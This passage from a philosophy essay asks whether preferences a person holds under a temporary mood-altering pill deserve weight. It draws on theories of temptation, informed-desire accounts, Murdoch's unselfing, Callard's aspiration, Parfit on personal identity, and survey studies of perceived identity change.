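*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by the economists Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, treats the weight as a fact about a person's character. People in its model choose the worldviews through which they judge their experiences. They differ in mindset flexibility, which determines how much weight they put on the worldview they expect to have, compared with the one they have now. If we apply this to the dinner, a guest takes the pill when her flexibility is above 0.6 (equivalently, when *a* is below 0.4). This could explain why one guest takes the pill and another with identical rankings refuses, but it doesn't show that either has the right amount of flexibility.

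### Which state is better to decide from

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn (2009) argued that decision theorists lack the information they need to choose a rule. In the usual models, a decision tree shows each choice a person may face, with the beliefs and preferences she would have at that point. Spohn described pairs of situations that have identical trees but seem to call for different choices.

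In one case, you are looking at a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and want to book a trip for €3,000. You could resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or you could sleep on it, with an even chance that the desire will be gone. Many people would sleep on it because they don't trust the brochure. In another case, you are about to walk down a street full of hawkers selling ornaments you don't want. You could ignore them, or listen, with an even chance that they will talk you into wanting one. Many people would ignore them. In both cases, you can either protect your present preference or expose it to an even chance of reversal, yet it seems reasonable to expose the desire for the trip and protect the indifference to the ornaments.

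Spohn concluded that the missing factor is whether the person regards a later state as better or worse to decide from. Learning something usually puts her in a better position, while forgetting, emotional turmoil and seduction put her in a worse one. But he allowed that someone may have learned to listen to her rare excitements and to value them above "boring soberness".

This objection applies to a weight that depends only on time or similarity, but Spohn's missing information could also help us set the weight. If fear makes the guest misjudge the people at the table on ordinary nights, and the pill lets her see that they like her, her altered ranking deserves more weight than its four hours would give it. If the pill makes her careless of other people's feelings, that ranking deserves less.

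She still has to make this judgement in one state or the other. At seven she may think elation is silly, and at nine she may think her usual reserve is cowardly. Spohn held that each person judges which of her states is superior, and admitted that building such judgements into a decision rule would be much more complicated than showing they are needed.

### Temptation

People are used to giving little weight to one kind of passing preference. In *Planning and Temptation* (1995), the philosopher Michael Bratman described a pianist who has dinner with a friend before each night's performance. The friend offers him good wine. All day, the pianist prefers to refuse it because drinking makes him play worse, but at the table he prefers to drink. Afterwards he will again wish he had played well.

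If his craving is mild, averaging the two rankings can still favor refusing. Suppose he gives refusing a 10 and drinking a 4 in the morning, then a 7 and a 9 at the table. With equal weights, refusing wins by 8.5 to 6.5. But if the craving is strong enough that he gives drinking a 20 at the table, drinking wins by 12 to 8.5. Most of us don't think a stronger craving makes giving in more sensible, so the craving seems to deserve less than equal weight.

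Bratman thought that a person who acts on plans has a reason to stick to this one, because at the end of the evening he will be glad if he did and will regret it if he didn't. Richard Holton argued in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that people make resolutions to withstand desires they expect to have. Temptation often changes what a person judges best as well as what he wants, so if he reconsiders at the table he will probably give in. It can therefore be rational not to reconsider.

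Johanna Thoma (2018), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, was not convinced by arguments that resisting temptation serves a person's ends better. If the standard of rationality is what the pianist prefers at the moment of choice, these arguments can't show that he should refuse the wine, since at that moment he prefers it. If the standard is something more lasting, he should refuse because refusing does better by that standard, and no special argument about plans is needed. The remaining question is which preferences count, and the pianist's resolve can't settle it.

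The timing of the harm distinguishes temptation from a welcome mood better than duration or pleasure does, since the two can last equally long and feel equally good. The pianist enjoys the wine at dinner and plays badly because of it later, when he no longer wants it. The guest speaks and enjoys speaking within the same four hours, and if she is careful, she suffers little harm afterwards.

Another sign is what the person wanted from the change beforehand. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more than he does. He could get there by spending more time with his friend Gail. If Giang finds himself enjoying a silly conversation, his new preference is one he hoped to have. The pianist never hoped to want the wine, and he is closer to Schelling's rival selves, who try to frustrate one another.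 Being welcome in advance isn't a guarantee, though. A man may look forward all week to getting drunk and still do things that evening for which his wish gave him no good reason. (Whether his approval the next day would count for more is a separate question, which also matters for patients who consent to psychedelic treatment.)

The same pill can produce both kinds of preference in one evening. Suppose the guest wants to tell a story about her holiday and another about her friend's divorce. Pettigrew's formula gives each self a single weight for everything. But she has good reason to let her altered ranking decide about the holiday story and almost none to let it decide about the divorce story, because she and her friend will still be dealing with the gossip next week.

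## The view that improvement needs a standard outside the ranking

The guest can use averaging to choose between two rankings, but not to determine whether one of them is better. A ranking isn't better just because she can satisfy it more fully. If it were, a person could improve by learning to want whatever she already has, or by taking the pill that would make her blissfully happy to watch a candle.

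The philosopher Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, applied this idea to an extreme case, an imaginary "preference adjustment machine". The machine deletes all of its user's unsatisfied preferences, then gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she badly wants it to be even. Nobody could have more satisfied preferences, but using the machine hardly seems like an achievement. A second-order preference for keeping her old desires wouldn't protect her, because the machine would change that preference first.

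Learning to want what is available can be reasonable, though. Zinke described a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents would do well to interest her in painting, sport or punk music. Zinke considered a rule that would allow this but not the machine: satisfy people's existing preferences, and change them only if they can't be satisfied. She doubted that anyone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction could justify the rule, because its appeal seems to come from autonomy or identity. Under the rule, the dinner guest should also skip the pill, since she can satisfy her wish to listen by listening. That may be good advice, but it doesn't settle whether she would be better as a talker.

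The guest can refuse the machine just because she doesn't want it at seven o'clock, but Charlie, the depressed man who is sure that life is meaningless, can refuse his cure on the same grounds. We therefore can't judge whether a ranking has become better by the amount of satisfaction or by loyalty to present preferences, and improvement seems to need some further measure. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist described the similar difficulty of finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable.

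### What a fully informed self would want

One possible standard is what a person would prefer if their preferences were corrected. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of you would want you to want. This avoids a problem, because someone who knew everything would have no wish to ask for directions, but you may be lost and need to ask. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper on these theories, framed the question as what my "Ideal Advisor" would have me pursue.

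Loeb (1995) traced the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it could motivate her, and that her motives improve as she becomes better informed.

On this account, a mood gives insight if the person would keep the preferences it brings after taking in the facts, and otherwise it distorts. The guest can test her wishes one at a time. At nine o'clock she wants to tell the story of her friend's divorce. If she pictured her friend hearing about it on Monday, she would probably lose that wish but still want to describe her holiday. The test can also count against her ordinary ranking. She may dread speaking because a silence once followed one of her remarks. If the dread would fade once she took in a friend's explanation that the others had been thinking about what she said, the pill gives her a preference she would have had anyway with better information.

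Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Some things can be learned only by living through them, so the advisor would have to live each of a person's possible lives. If she lived them in turn and remembered them all, she couldn't find out what a life is like for someone who has known nothing else. For example, an evening of listening must feel different to a woman who remembers giving a thousand triumphant speeches. The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover the memories at the end. But the judgements she made during those lives might conflict, and she would need some tastes of her own to decide between them.

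Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, a woman with unlimited time might not care much how she spent an evening.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, described the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives, including what each would be like to live. She objected that points of view can't be combined the way pieces of information can. What a person notices and feels depends on her character, so nobody can experience a dinner as a shy person and a bold person would at the same time.

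*Against utilitarianism* summarizes Sobel's argument on LessWrong. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that the argument assumes the advisor must never be wrong. An advisor who can make mistakes may still be useful. One reader imagined Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. We can judge that Alice has the better life without living as either of them. Another reader suggested that if equally well-informed advisors disagree about two lives, perhaps neither is better.

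The guest's choice is closer to the case of Alice and Bob than to a survey of every possible life, because she is comparing two kinds of evening, both of which she has experienced. But Rosati's problem still applies on a small scale, since she can't be shy and elated at once. Some accounts of ideal preferences settle the matter by definition. Richard Arneson's, which Zinke quotes, asks what a person would want if she deliberated thoroughly, with full information and "in a calm mood", which excludes the guest at nine o'clock whatever her reasons. The rule works well for anger and infatuation. But if the guest's ordinary, sober state includes an unreasonable dread of other people, it may not be the best state to deliberate in either.

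Charlie's case depends even more on the advisor's mood. He could accept every fact and still find life pointless, so a fully informed Charlie might advise against the cure if he were still depressed, but would probably recommend it if he weren't. We can't decide from the facts alone which of the two to consult. If we choose the second because depression distorts judgement, we have assumed what the test was supposed to show.

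A sceptic can go further and ask why anyone should prefer the advisor's judgement. David Enoch (2005), quoted by a reader of gwern's summary, compared idealizing a person's responses to checking the batteries in a watch. Checking them makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's responses make things good for her, it isn't clear why her informed responses should count for more.

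A defender could answer that people want their preferences to be informed. Most probably do, and would feel cheated if they found out they had wanted something by mistake. But this is another preference, which someone might not have. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, gave a similar answer to another of Rosati's objections. Rosati had argued that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person she should be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replied that a person's ideals should count among her motives. This helps a guest who admires people who speak up, but the advisor's judgement then depends on what she already cares about, even though it is outside the ranking she has at seven or at nine.

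### Seeing what fear or habit hides

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch looked for the standard in the world, not in an improved version of the person choosing. She thought that people usually see their surroundings through an anxious, self-preoccupied "falsifying veil". In one example, she is looking out of a window, brooding over some damage to her prestige, when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a moment she is aware of nothing but the bird. When she thinks about her prestige again, the damage seems less important. Murdoch called this change "unselfing".

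In another of Murdoch's examples, a woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law common and tiresome but is always polite to her. Then she admits that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch supposes that the couple may have emigrated, so the daughter-in-law's behaviour needn't have changed. The mother-in-law has learned to give her what Murdoch called "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

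*Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) uses these ideas to explain how psychedelic drugs might change what people value. The theory depends on salience, meaning how important something seems at a given moment. A person's sense of self works as a filter that makes whatever affects her own plans and standing seem more important. People need this filter to get through the day, but stress, suffering or addiction can make it so strong that they notice little beyond their own concerns.

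In Kähönen's account, a drug that weakens the filter can affect a person's values in steps. She first becomes less absorbed in herself. She may then notice the value of other things, such as a painting, a friend or a forest, and later some of these values may come to motivate her. Each step makes the next possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kähönen argues only that people should balance their own interests against wider goods, not that they should be selfless all the time.

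The guest's dread of speaking fits Murdoch's description well. She looks modest when she sits quietly, but she may be thinking mostly about how she would sound. Without the dread, she might notice that the man opposite has been trying to join the conversation for ten minutes. But the pill might also make her so pleased with her own stories that she notices nobody. Speaking would come first in her ranking either way, so we can't tell from the ranking which has happened. We would need to ask what she noticed. If she can say the next morning who seemed unhappy and who wanted to speak, and the others confirm it, the pill probably helped her see them better.

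However, being less concerned with oneself isn't enough for insight. Kähönen points out that the Manson Family, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and various neo-Nazis have used psychedelics with no apparent challenge to their values, which the drugs may even have strengthened. Psychedelics make people more suggestible, and someone who stops thinking about himself may devote himself to a group that hates outsiders. On Murdoch's account, loving attention works best together with honest self-criticism, as it does for the mother-in-law. This is a particular problem for drugs, since a pill that stops the guest worrying about herself may also stop her criticizing herself.

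Charlie's depression seems to be a good example of the veil. According to Kähönen, suffering and rumination tend to make people self-centred, which causes more suffering. Charlie may no longer notice music or his sister's jokes. If the cured Charlie can appreciate these things and still knows everything he knew about illness and death, he sees more than he did before. But the other Charlie, who campaigns against suffering, already pays attention to people besides himself. If his cure worked by making him stop noticing their pain, the cure would be the veil. What each man notices therefore gives us a reason to treat the two cases differently.

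Someone might still doubt that unselfish people see more truly, and suspect that Murdoch just liked them better. Murdoch herself allowed that some people would say the mother-in-law was deluding herself, perhaps because she couldn't bear to think that her son had made a mistake. Kähönen says that the theory could work if values are only shared among humans, or even relative to a culture, but that it probably doesn't fit subjectivism, which makes value depend on each person's own attitudes. A subjectivist can still accept part of the theory, because the man opposite did want to speak, and the guest can notice that fact or miss it. But a subjectivist will deny that there is a similar fact about whether his wish should matter more to her than her own story.

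### A first view of a value

Another reason the guest might take the pill is that she suspects talkative people enjoy something in conversation that she has missed. She can't yet say what it is, so she can't tell whether it is worth much to her.

The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people in this position in her book *Aspiration* (2018). *Epiphanies and aspirations* (Kähönen, 2024) explains that Callard's aspirant works to acquire a value that she so far grasps only in part. Someone who takes up classical music may find most of it dull but keep listening because she has an inkling of its value. Callard calls her reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value that she will understand properly only if she succeeds. Unlike MacIntosh's reasons for revising preferences, a proleptic reason doesn't have to come from what she already values.

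Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious person pursues things whose value she already understands, such as wealth or fame. A guest who takes the pill only to get a job is ambitious in this sense. She may become more talkative, but she isn't trying to learn why talking is worthwhile.

Callard described aspiration as gradual and effortful, which taking a pill doesn't seem to be. But she also mentioned that it might begin with a sudden encounter with a value that a person didn't expect. Kähönen develops this remark by combining it with Sophie Grace Chappell's account of epiphanies, overwhelming experiences in which something's value becomes apparent. Kähönen compares learning a value to crossing a series of hills. People see the value clearly from each hilltop and less clearly in between, so they have to keep walking even when it is harder to see.

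One of Kähönen's examples comes from Albert Hofmann, the chemist who first made LSD. Hofmann met a young businessman who thanked him for the drug, saying that he used to be a complete materialist but now had a sense for art, literature and philosophy. LSD may have shown him that books had something to offer, but he would still have had to read them.

This suggests a way to tell a first view of a value from an illusion. If the guest discovered something about conversation at nine o'clock, she should be able to find more of it when she is sober. She could skip the pill at the next dinner, ask her neighbour a question and see whether the answer interests her. She should also be able to find out that she was partly wrong, perhaps by realizing that she enjoyed one exchange because she was winning it and another because she was learning something. If she can find nothing in conversation without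 another pill, she may have learned only what it is like to be elated. The candle would probably fail this test, because there seems to be nothing more to discover in the flame once the bliss has gone, though a meditator might disagree.

A temporary pill might be more useful to Charlie than the permanent one he refuses. Suppose it made a piece of music seem worth hearing for one evening. The next morning he would be depressed again and could dismiss the experience as an illusion, but he might also remember it well enough to wonder whether he had been missing something. That would give him a reason to seek treatment, which his own ranking couldn't, though depression may not leave him the energy to act on it.

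But a cult recruit can also begin with an inkling, work hard, and find more and more meaning in the cult's teachings, and this may feel to him just like learning. Kähönen accepts that epiphanies are fallible, and cites research suggesting that people may be less willing to revise what they learn in such states. That should worry the guest, since her test requires her to be able to change her mind. Kähönen answers the suspicion that epiphanies are wishful projections by saying that they aren't systematically mistaken. However, the chapter's minimum claim is that they can open certain ways of valuing things, whether or not these are reliable.

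A sceptic will say that we call the music lover an aspirant and the recruit a dupe because we prefer music to cults. A cult member might say the opposite. Callard explains how someone can rationally pursue a value before she fully understands it, but not which values are worth pursuing. But the sceptic's argument applies equally to the guest's ordinary ranking. If every standard is only someone's preference, the sceptic has no better grounds for calling the guest's new love of conversation a distortion than for calling it an insight.

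## Whether a changed ranking means a different person

The guest's new love of conversation can improve her only if she is still the same person. Some would say that the woman telling stories at nine o'clock is someone else, and that nothing that happens to this woman can therefore make the guest better or better off.

MacIntosh stated a strong form of this objection in order to answer it.

1. An agent is her present preferences.
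2. Anyone with different preferences is therefore a different agent.
3. So nobody can satisfy her preferences by changing them, because she would no longer exist to have them satisfied.

The last step doesn't follow even if the first two are right, because people can want things they won't be around for. The mother who bought life insurance did. If the guest wants the host's job only so that her children will have money, she could take the pill even if it ended her. But she can't hold the job herself if she is gone, just as a dead person can't have marbles.

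The strong form of this view applies to every change of preference, but a milder one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Replacement Model, applies only to deep changes. On this model, someone who loses her core preferences through a transformative experience is replaced by the person who has the new ones. A wish to talk at one dinner is hardly a core preference, so a defender of the model could let the guest take her pill.

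### Two meanings of "the same person"

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. We use both senses when we say that a man is no longer the same person after his accident. We mean that the same man now has a different character.

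A guest who says "I wasn't myself last night" also means that she behaved out of character. If she thought a different woman had told the stories, she would have nothing to be embarrassed about.

The strong objection works only if the guest has ceased to exist, so it depends on a claim about numerical identity. A friend who misses the quiet guest and complains that the pill makes her "a different person" needs only the everyday sense of that phrase. The argument for protecting one's present preferences doesn't depend on either sense. Gandhi refuses the murder pill because people would die, whether or not the killer was still Gandhi.

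The woman can prefer listening at seven and speaking at nine and still be numerically the same person, because one thing can have different properties at different times. If numerical identity required a thing to keep all the same properties over time, the red ball could never have been white. MacIntosh compared the stages of a person's life to the parts of her body, which differ from one another and still belong to one person.

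Some changes may still be so great that nobody could survive them. To find out whether reordering someone's preferences is one of them, we need an account of what it takes for a person to continue to exist.

### Bodies, memories and character

On the bodily account, a person survives as long as enough of her brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person and nobody else ends up with enough of it. The brain's material can change gradually. Parfit compares this to a wooden ship that remains the same ship after fifty years of repairs in harbour have replaced all its original wood.

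On this account, the guest is the same person all evening because she has the same brain. It makes no difference how much her ranking changes, how long the change lasts or who caused it. Even if a drug permanently gave a saint the wishes of a torturer, the saint would still be the same person.

The psychological account goes back to John Locke, who suggested that a person is the one who had the experiences she remembers. As it stands, this can't be right, because it would make it impossible to forget one's own experiences. Parfit couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning, but he had certainly done it. He therefore added other direct connections besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, a desire or a trait. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if at least half as many direct connections hold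 between them as hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Parfit then defined psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 60 may have few direct connections to herself at 20, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back to 20.

Suppose that 2,000 direct connections normally hold from one day to the next, so that 1,000 are enough (these numbers are invented). If the pill breaks 100 of them, mostly wishes about speaking and fears of embarrassment, the guest still has 1,900. At nine o'clock she remembers the drive to the dinner, knows who her friends are and intends to pay the babysitter. The loss may be larger than 100 because, as MacIntosh pointed out, people with different values may remember the same event as pleasant or awful, and may disagree about what is relevant to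 a decision. But this account would imply that she was gone only if the pill disrupted most of her mind, not just her ranking.

The cause of the change may also matter. Parfit described a narrow version of the account, on which continuity must have its normal cause. Growing older and deciding to change are both normal causes of a changed character. Direct tampering with the brain isn't, if it produces radical, unwanted changes. The guest's pill tampers with her brain, but she wants the change and it isn't radical. Parfit preferred wider versions that allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He compared an unusual cause to an artificial eye, which would be just as good as a natural one if it gave a blind person the same visual experiences.

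Neither account supports the claim that an agent is her present preferences. On the first, her preferences are irrelevant to survival, and on the second, they are one kind of connection among many. A change of character can still matter. Parfit wrote that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's best-known example of such a change is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and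 that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the other person from it, unless something clouds his judgement. If a smoker makes you promise not to give him cigarettes, you may refuse him later however much he begs, because addiction is clouding his judgement. But the Russian's wife doesn't think her husband's judgement is clouded. Parfit thought she could still believe he can't release her, if she regards the promise as one she made to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

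This could support the strong objection if the young man had literally ceased to exist. In that case, his wife would be a widow, and the man asking for her consent would have no claim to the estates. Parfit said only that we may regard some events within a life as like birth or death in certain ways. His talk of earlier and later selves describes how closely the parts of one life are connected. The example is good evidence that a promise can outlast the wishes of the person who received it, but it doesn't show that a change of ideals ends anyone's existence.

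The guest can protect herself in a similar way, by having a friend promise at seven to hold her back from certain offers. If the guest says at nine that she has changed her mind, the friend has an easier decision than the Russian's wife, because she can reasonably suspect that the pill has clouded the guest's judgement. If the friend keeps her promise, the guest can also thank her or complain the next day, once the pill has worn off, whereas the young Russian never comes back to do either.

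The guest also can't escape blame by appealing to successive selves. Parfit thought that weak psychological connections to a past self could reduce what someone deserves. A man of ninety who has won the Nobel Peace Prize may not deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. But if a man says that it was only his past self who robbed the bank this morning, we can reply that it was him. When the guest wakes up after the dinner, she is in nearly the same position as the robber, and she may have to apologize for what she said at nine o'clock.

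### Changes a person reasons her way into

MacIntosh accepted that a great change of values is some evidence of a different person, but thought it matters how the change happened. He imagined Christ in the position of the government in his deterrence example, able to prevent an attack by coming to prefer retaliation. Christ would then have the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. In another version, someone chemically wipes Christ's brain against his will and conditions it to have the same values. MacIntosh held that Christ survives the first change but not the second.

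MacIntosh explained this by comparing preferences with beliefs. Someone who believes it will rain may see a better forecast and come to believe it won't. We don't doubt that she is the same person, because the evidence led her from one belief to the other. Preferences can develop in a similar way when a person's earlier aims give her a reason to acquire new ones and she acquires them for that reason. He thought that persons are by nature able to update themselves in this way, and that freezing someone's mind would make her less of a person rather than make her identity more secure.

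A guest who takes the pill to get the host's job seems to pass this test, even though a drug makes the change. Her aims at seven justify having the altered ranking, and she swallows the pill for that reason. If the host had slipped the same drug into her drink, the change would have been imposed on her, and on MacIntosh's view she might not survive it as the same person.

Most people who take a drink at a party belong in neither group. They want to feel relaxed, and the change in their ranking is a side effect that their aims neither require nor rule out. MacIntosh's theory doesn't clearly cover them, but he said that mild irrationality doesn't threaten identity and that we partly stipulate where to draw the line, so they presumably remain the same people when they drink.

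The imposed drug is a harder case for MacIntosh. Two guests might be elated on the same dose of the same drug, which one chose to take and the other didn't. Both tell their stories, remember their childhoods and recognize their husbands. It is hard to believe that the first woman is still the same person and the second has been replaced. When the second finds out, she will complain that someone drugged her and made her say things she regrets, which makes sense only if she was the one who said them. MacIntosh's distinction does matter, since the first woman is more responsible for what she said. But it seems to explain whether a change is a person's own doing, rather than whether she survives it.

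### Who comes back at midnight

By midnight the pill has worn off and the guest again prefers listening to speaking. If the change in her preferences meant that she ceased to exist when the pill took effect, we have to explain who she is now that her earlier preferences have returned.

The objector could say that the guest has come back into existence. A gap in a thing's existence isn't absurd. Parfit described a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, the watch doesn't exist during that month, though its owner gets the same watch back. Likewise, the guest might exist at seven and at midnight, but not at nine.

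However, the objector needs a reason to think that the same woman has come back. If an agent is just her preferences, having the same ranking again is enough, but then a man across the table with exactly that ranking would also be the guest. He would be a different person who is like her in that respect, just as the two white billiard balls are alike but separate. To rule him out, the objector has to add something that connects the woman at midnight with the woman at seven, such as her brain or her memories.

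These connections also run through the hours in between. The same brain was working at nine, and the woman at midnight remembers telling the stories. So if the connections make her the woman who arrived at seven, they also make her the woman who spoke at nine. Numerical identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the woman who arrived at seven is the woman who spoke at nine, and there was no gap.

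The watch is a poor comparison in any case, because it wasn't telling the time while it lay in pieces, whereas somebody is talking at nine o'clock. If she isn't the guest, the pill has created a new person for four hours, and the objector should be at least as worried that this person stops existing at midnight.

The objector could instead say that the woman at midnight is a third person, and that the guest never comes back. But hunger also changes how people rank their options, so on this view the guest would cease to exist if she got hungry before dinner. The objection would then give her no more reason to avoid the pill than to avoid skipping lunch, and nobody would exist long enough to carry out a plan.

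A better reply is that the guest still has her ordinary ranking at nine, just as a sleeping woman still prefers tea to coffee. The ranking doesn't guide what she does then, but it will again when the pill wears off. This is plausible for a short-lived state. But if an agent consists of the preferences she has in this lasting sense, she continues to exist throughout the evening, and the objection applies only to permanent changes.

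MacIntosh's account has its own problem with the change back at midnight. The elated woman wants to listen again because the drug wears off, perhaps in the middle of a story and against her wishes, not because she has reasoned her way back. By her standards at nine, this change is as much imposed as the one caused by the spiked drink. MacIntosh could answer that the woman planned for it at seven, but a guest who had forgotten that the effect was temporary would surely also survive its end.

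We can still say that something of the guest is missing at nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chan's distinction between metaphysical identity, which lasts through a transformation, and practical identity, which consists of such things as a person's core preferences, goals and way of moving through the world. Chan thought that self-interest depends on practical identity. Pascal argued that an unbeliever should try to believe in God for the sake of eternal happiness, but on Chan's view this happiness wouldn't benefit the unbeliever, because faith would make him someone else in the practical sense. If the guest has built her life around being discreet, four hours of indiscretion might interrupt her practical identity in a small way. Its return isn't puzzling, since people often go back to an earlier practical identity.

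L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine a very different future from the inside, with the preferences they would have then. Some philosophers take this as another way the earlier person ends. The guest may be able to imagine such a future after a dozen dinners. Even if she can't, requiring this for her to remain the same person seems too strict, since few adults can imagine from the inside what they were like at two, though they were once that age.

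Parfit would add that the objector may be asking for a fact that doesn't exist. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether this is the old club, we can know everything that happened and still have no answer. Parfit called such questions empty, and thought some questions about whether a person has survived are empty too. In his view, what matters is how far a person's memories, intentions and character continue, whether or not we call her the same person, and in the guest's case nearly all of them do.

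### What people judge

The Russian's story persuades readers only if they share his wife's reaction. Psychologists and philosophers have studied what such reactions depend on. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a 2014 online survey in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people about imaginary cases, including a brain transplant. Respondents treated moral traits as more central to identity than other mental capacities.

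Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real patients in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. They recruited 248 volunteers through online support groups. Most were the patient's spouse or partner. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, one common form of which makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. The volunteers rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits, some closely related to morality and some not, and answered four questions about identity. These are the average answers to three of those questions and to a question about daily life.

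| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How impaired in daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in daily impairment, so the overall severity of the illness doesn't explain the other rows. When Strohminger and Nichols put the symptoms into one statistical model, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change. Its standardized coefficient was 0.73, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, other things being equal. Language loss had a coefficient of 0.15, while memory loss, depression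 and changes in the less moral traits had no measurable effect.

This is surprising if people ordinarily think of identity as Locke did. But the same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so someone hurt by a husband's behaviour might rate both worse. The questions also fit the everyday sense of "the same person" better than the numerical one. An average of 2.99 out of 5 isn't evidence that these wives and husbands believed their spouses had ceased to exist.

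Tobia tried to ask about numerical identity directly in a 2015 experiment. He used a story based on Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain. In one version, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and changes for the worse. In the other, he changes for the better. Participants then read that Art thinks there is still one person, who is different in some respects, while Bart thinks there are two. They marked their own view on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart). *One—But Not the Same* reports that participants were more inclined to say Phineas was still the same person if he had improved.

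This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer facts about survival from such judgements. Going from kind to cruel is as large a change as the reverse, and on either the bodily or the psychological account, the direction shouldn't matter if the cause is the same. People may be judging something else, such as whether the man is still true to the good person they assume he was underneath. Or they may really think that survival depends on staying good, but then they need to explain how a person can survive losing her vices but not her virtues.

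The Russian's story may be persuasive partly for the same reason. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia noted that most readers will see the Russian's loss of ideals as a decline, and he wrote another version in which the young heir starts out with anti-socialist ideals. Readers who are less inclined to say that this young man ceases to exist when he becomes generous are probably reacting to the decline in the original story, not just to the size of the change.

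Researchers also disagree about whether people rely on morality when judging if someone is still the same person. In a talk on how people judge changes in themselves, Molouki (2015) reported that moral changes again seemed the most disruptive. But Taylor, Kalbach and Rose concluded from three studies that people's judgements depend directly on whether someone keeps his purpose. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that such judgements partly reflect beliefs about identity, but acknowledges that its design can't fully separate these from beliefs about similarity.

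Unlike the guest, none of these patients or characters chose to change. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* describes a commentary in which Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might be more willing to call the new Gage the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. The guest embraces her new character at nine o'clock, and she already wanted it at seven.

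Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, came closer to her situation. In four studies, they asked young, healthy people about taking drugs to enhance their own traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), the participants ranked 19 traits by how fundamental they were. Kindness came first, mood fourth, social comfort sixth and reflexes last. The concern participants mentioned most was authenticity. The guest's pill affects both mood and social comfort, so we should expect that many people who would happily take a pill to stay awake would refuse this one.

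But when an advertising slogan described a drug as enabling the fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. They seem to have been worried that the drug would replace something in them rather than release it. A slogan can change that impression without changing whether someone who takes the drug remains the same person.

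We can learn from judgements like these what people value in one another and fear losing. They can also help to explain why a wife stays loyal to the man her husband used to be. If some questions about survival are empty, as Parfit believed, common usage may be a good guide to what we should call the result. But the guest at nine isn't a borderline case on either the bodily or the psychological account, and the other guests' opinions wouldn't make her one. If her friends judge as Tobia's participants did, they may say that she isn't herself when she gossips about the divorce and that she has finally come out of her shell when she describes her holiday, but they will still expect her to be the one who apologizes on Monday.

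## What experiments show about moods and choices

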